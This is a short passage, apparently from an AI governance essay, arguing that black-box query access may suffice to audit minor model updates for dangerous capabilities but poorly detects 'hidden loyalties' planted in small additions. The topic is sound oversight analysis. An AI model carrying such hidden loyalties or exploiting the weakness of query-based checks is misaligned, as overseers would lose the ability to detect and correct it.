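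Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update to an existing model. This makes sense for dangerous capabilities, because a minor update is unlikely to give a harmless model expert knowledge of nerve agents. The same rule would work poorly for hidden loyalties, because a company might call additions as small as Lamerton and Roger's a minor update, and querying a model is a weak way to find hidden loyalties.
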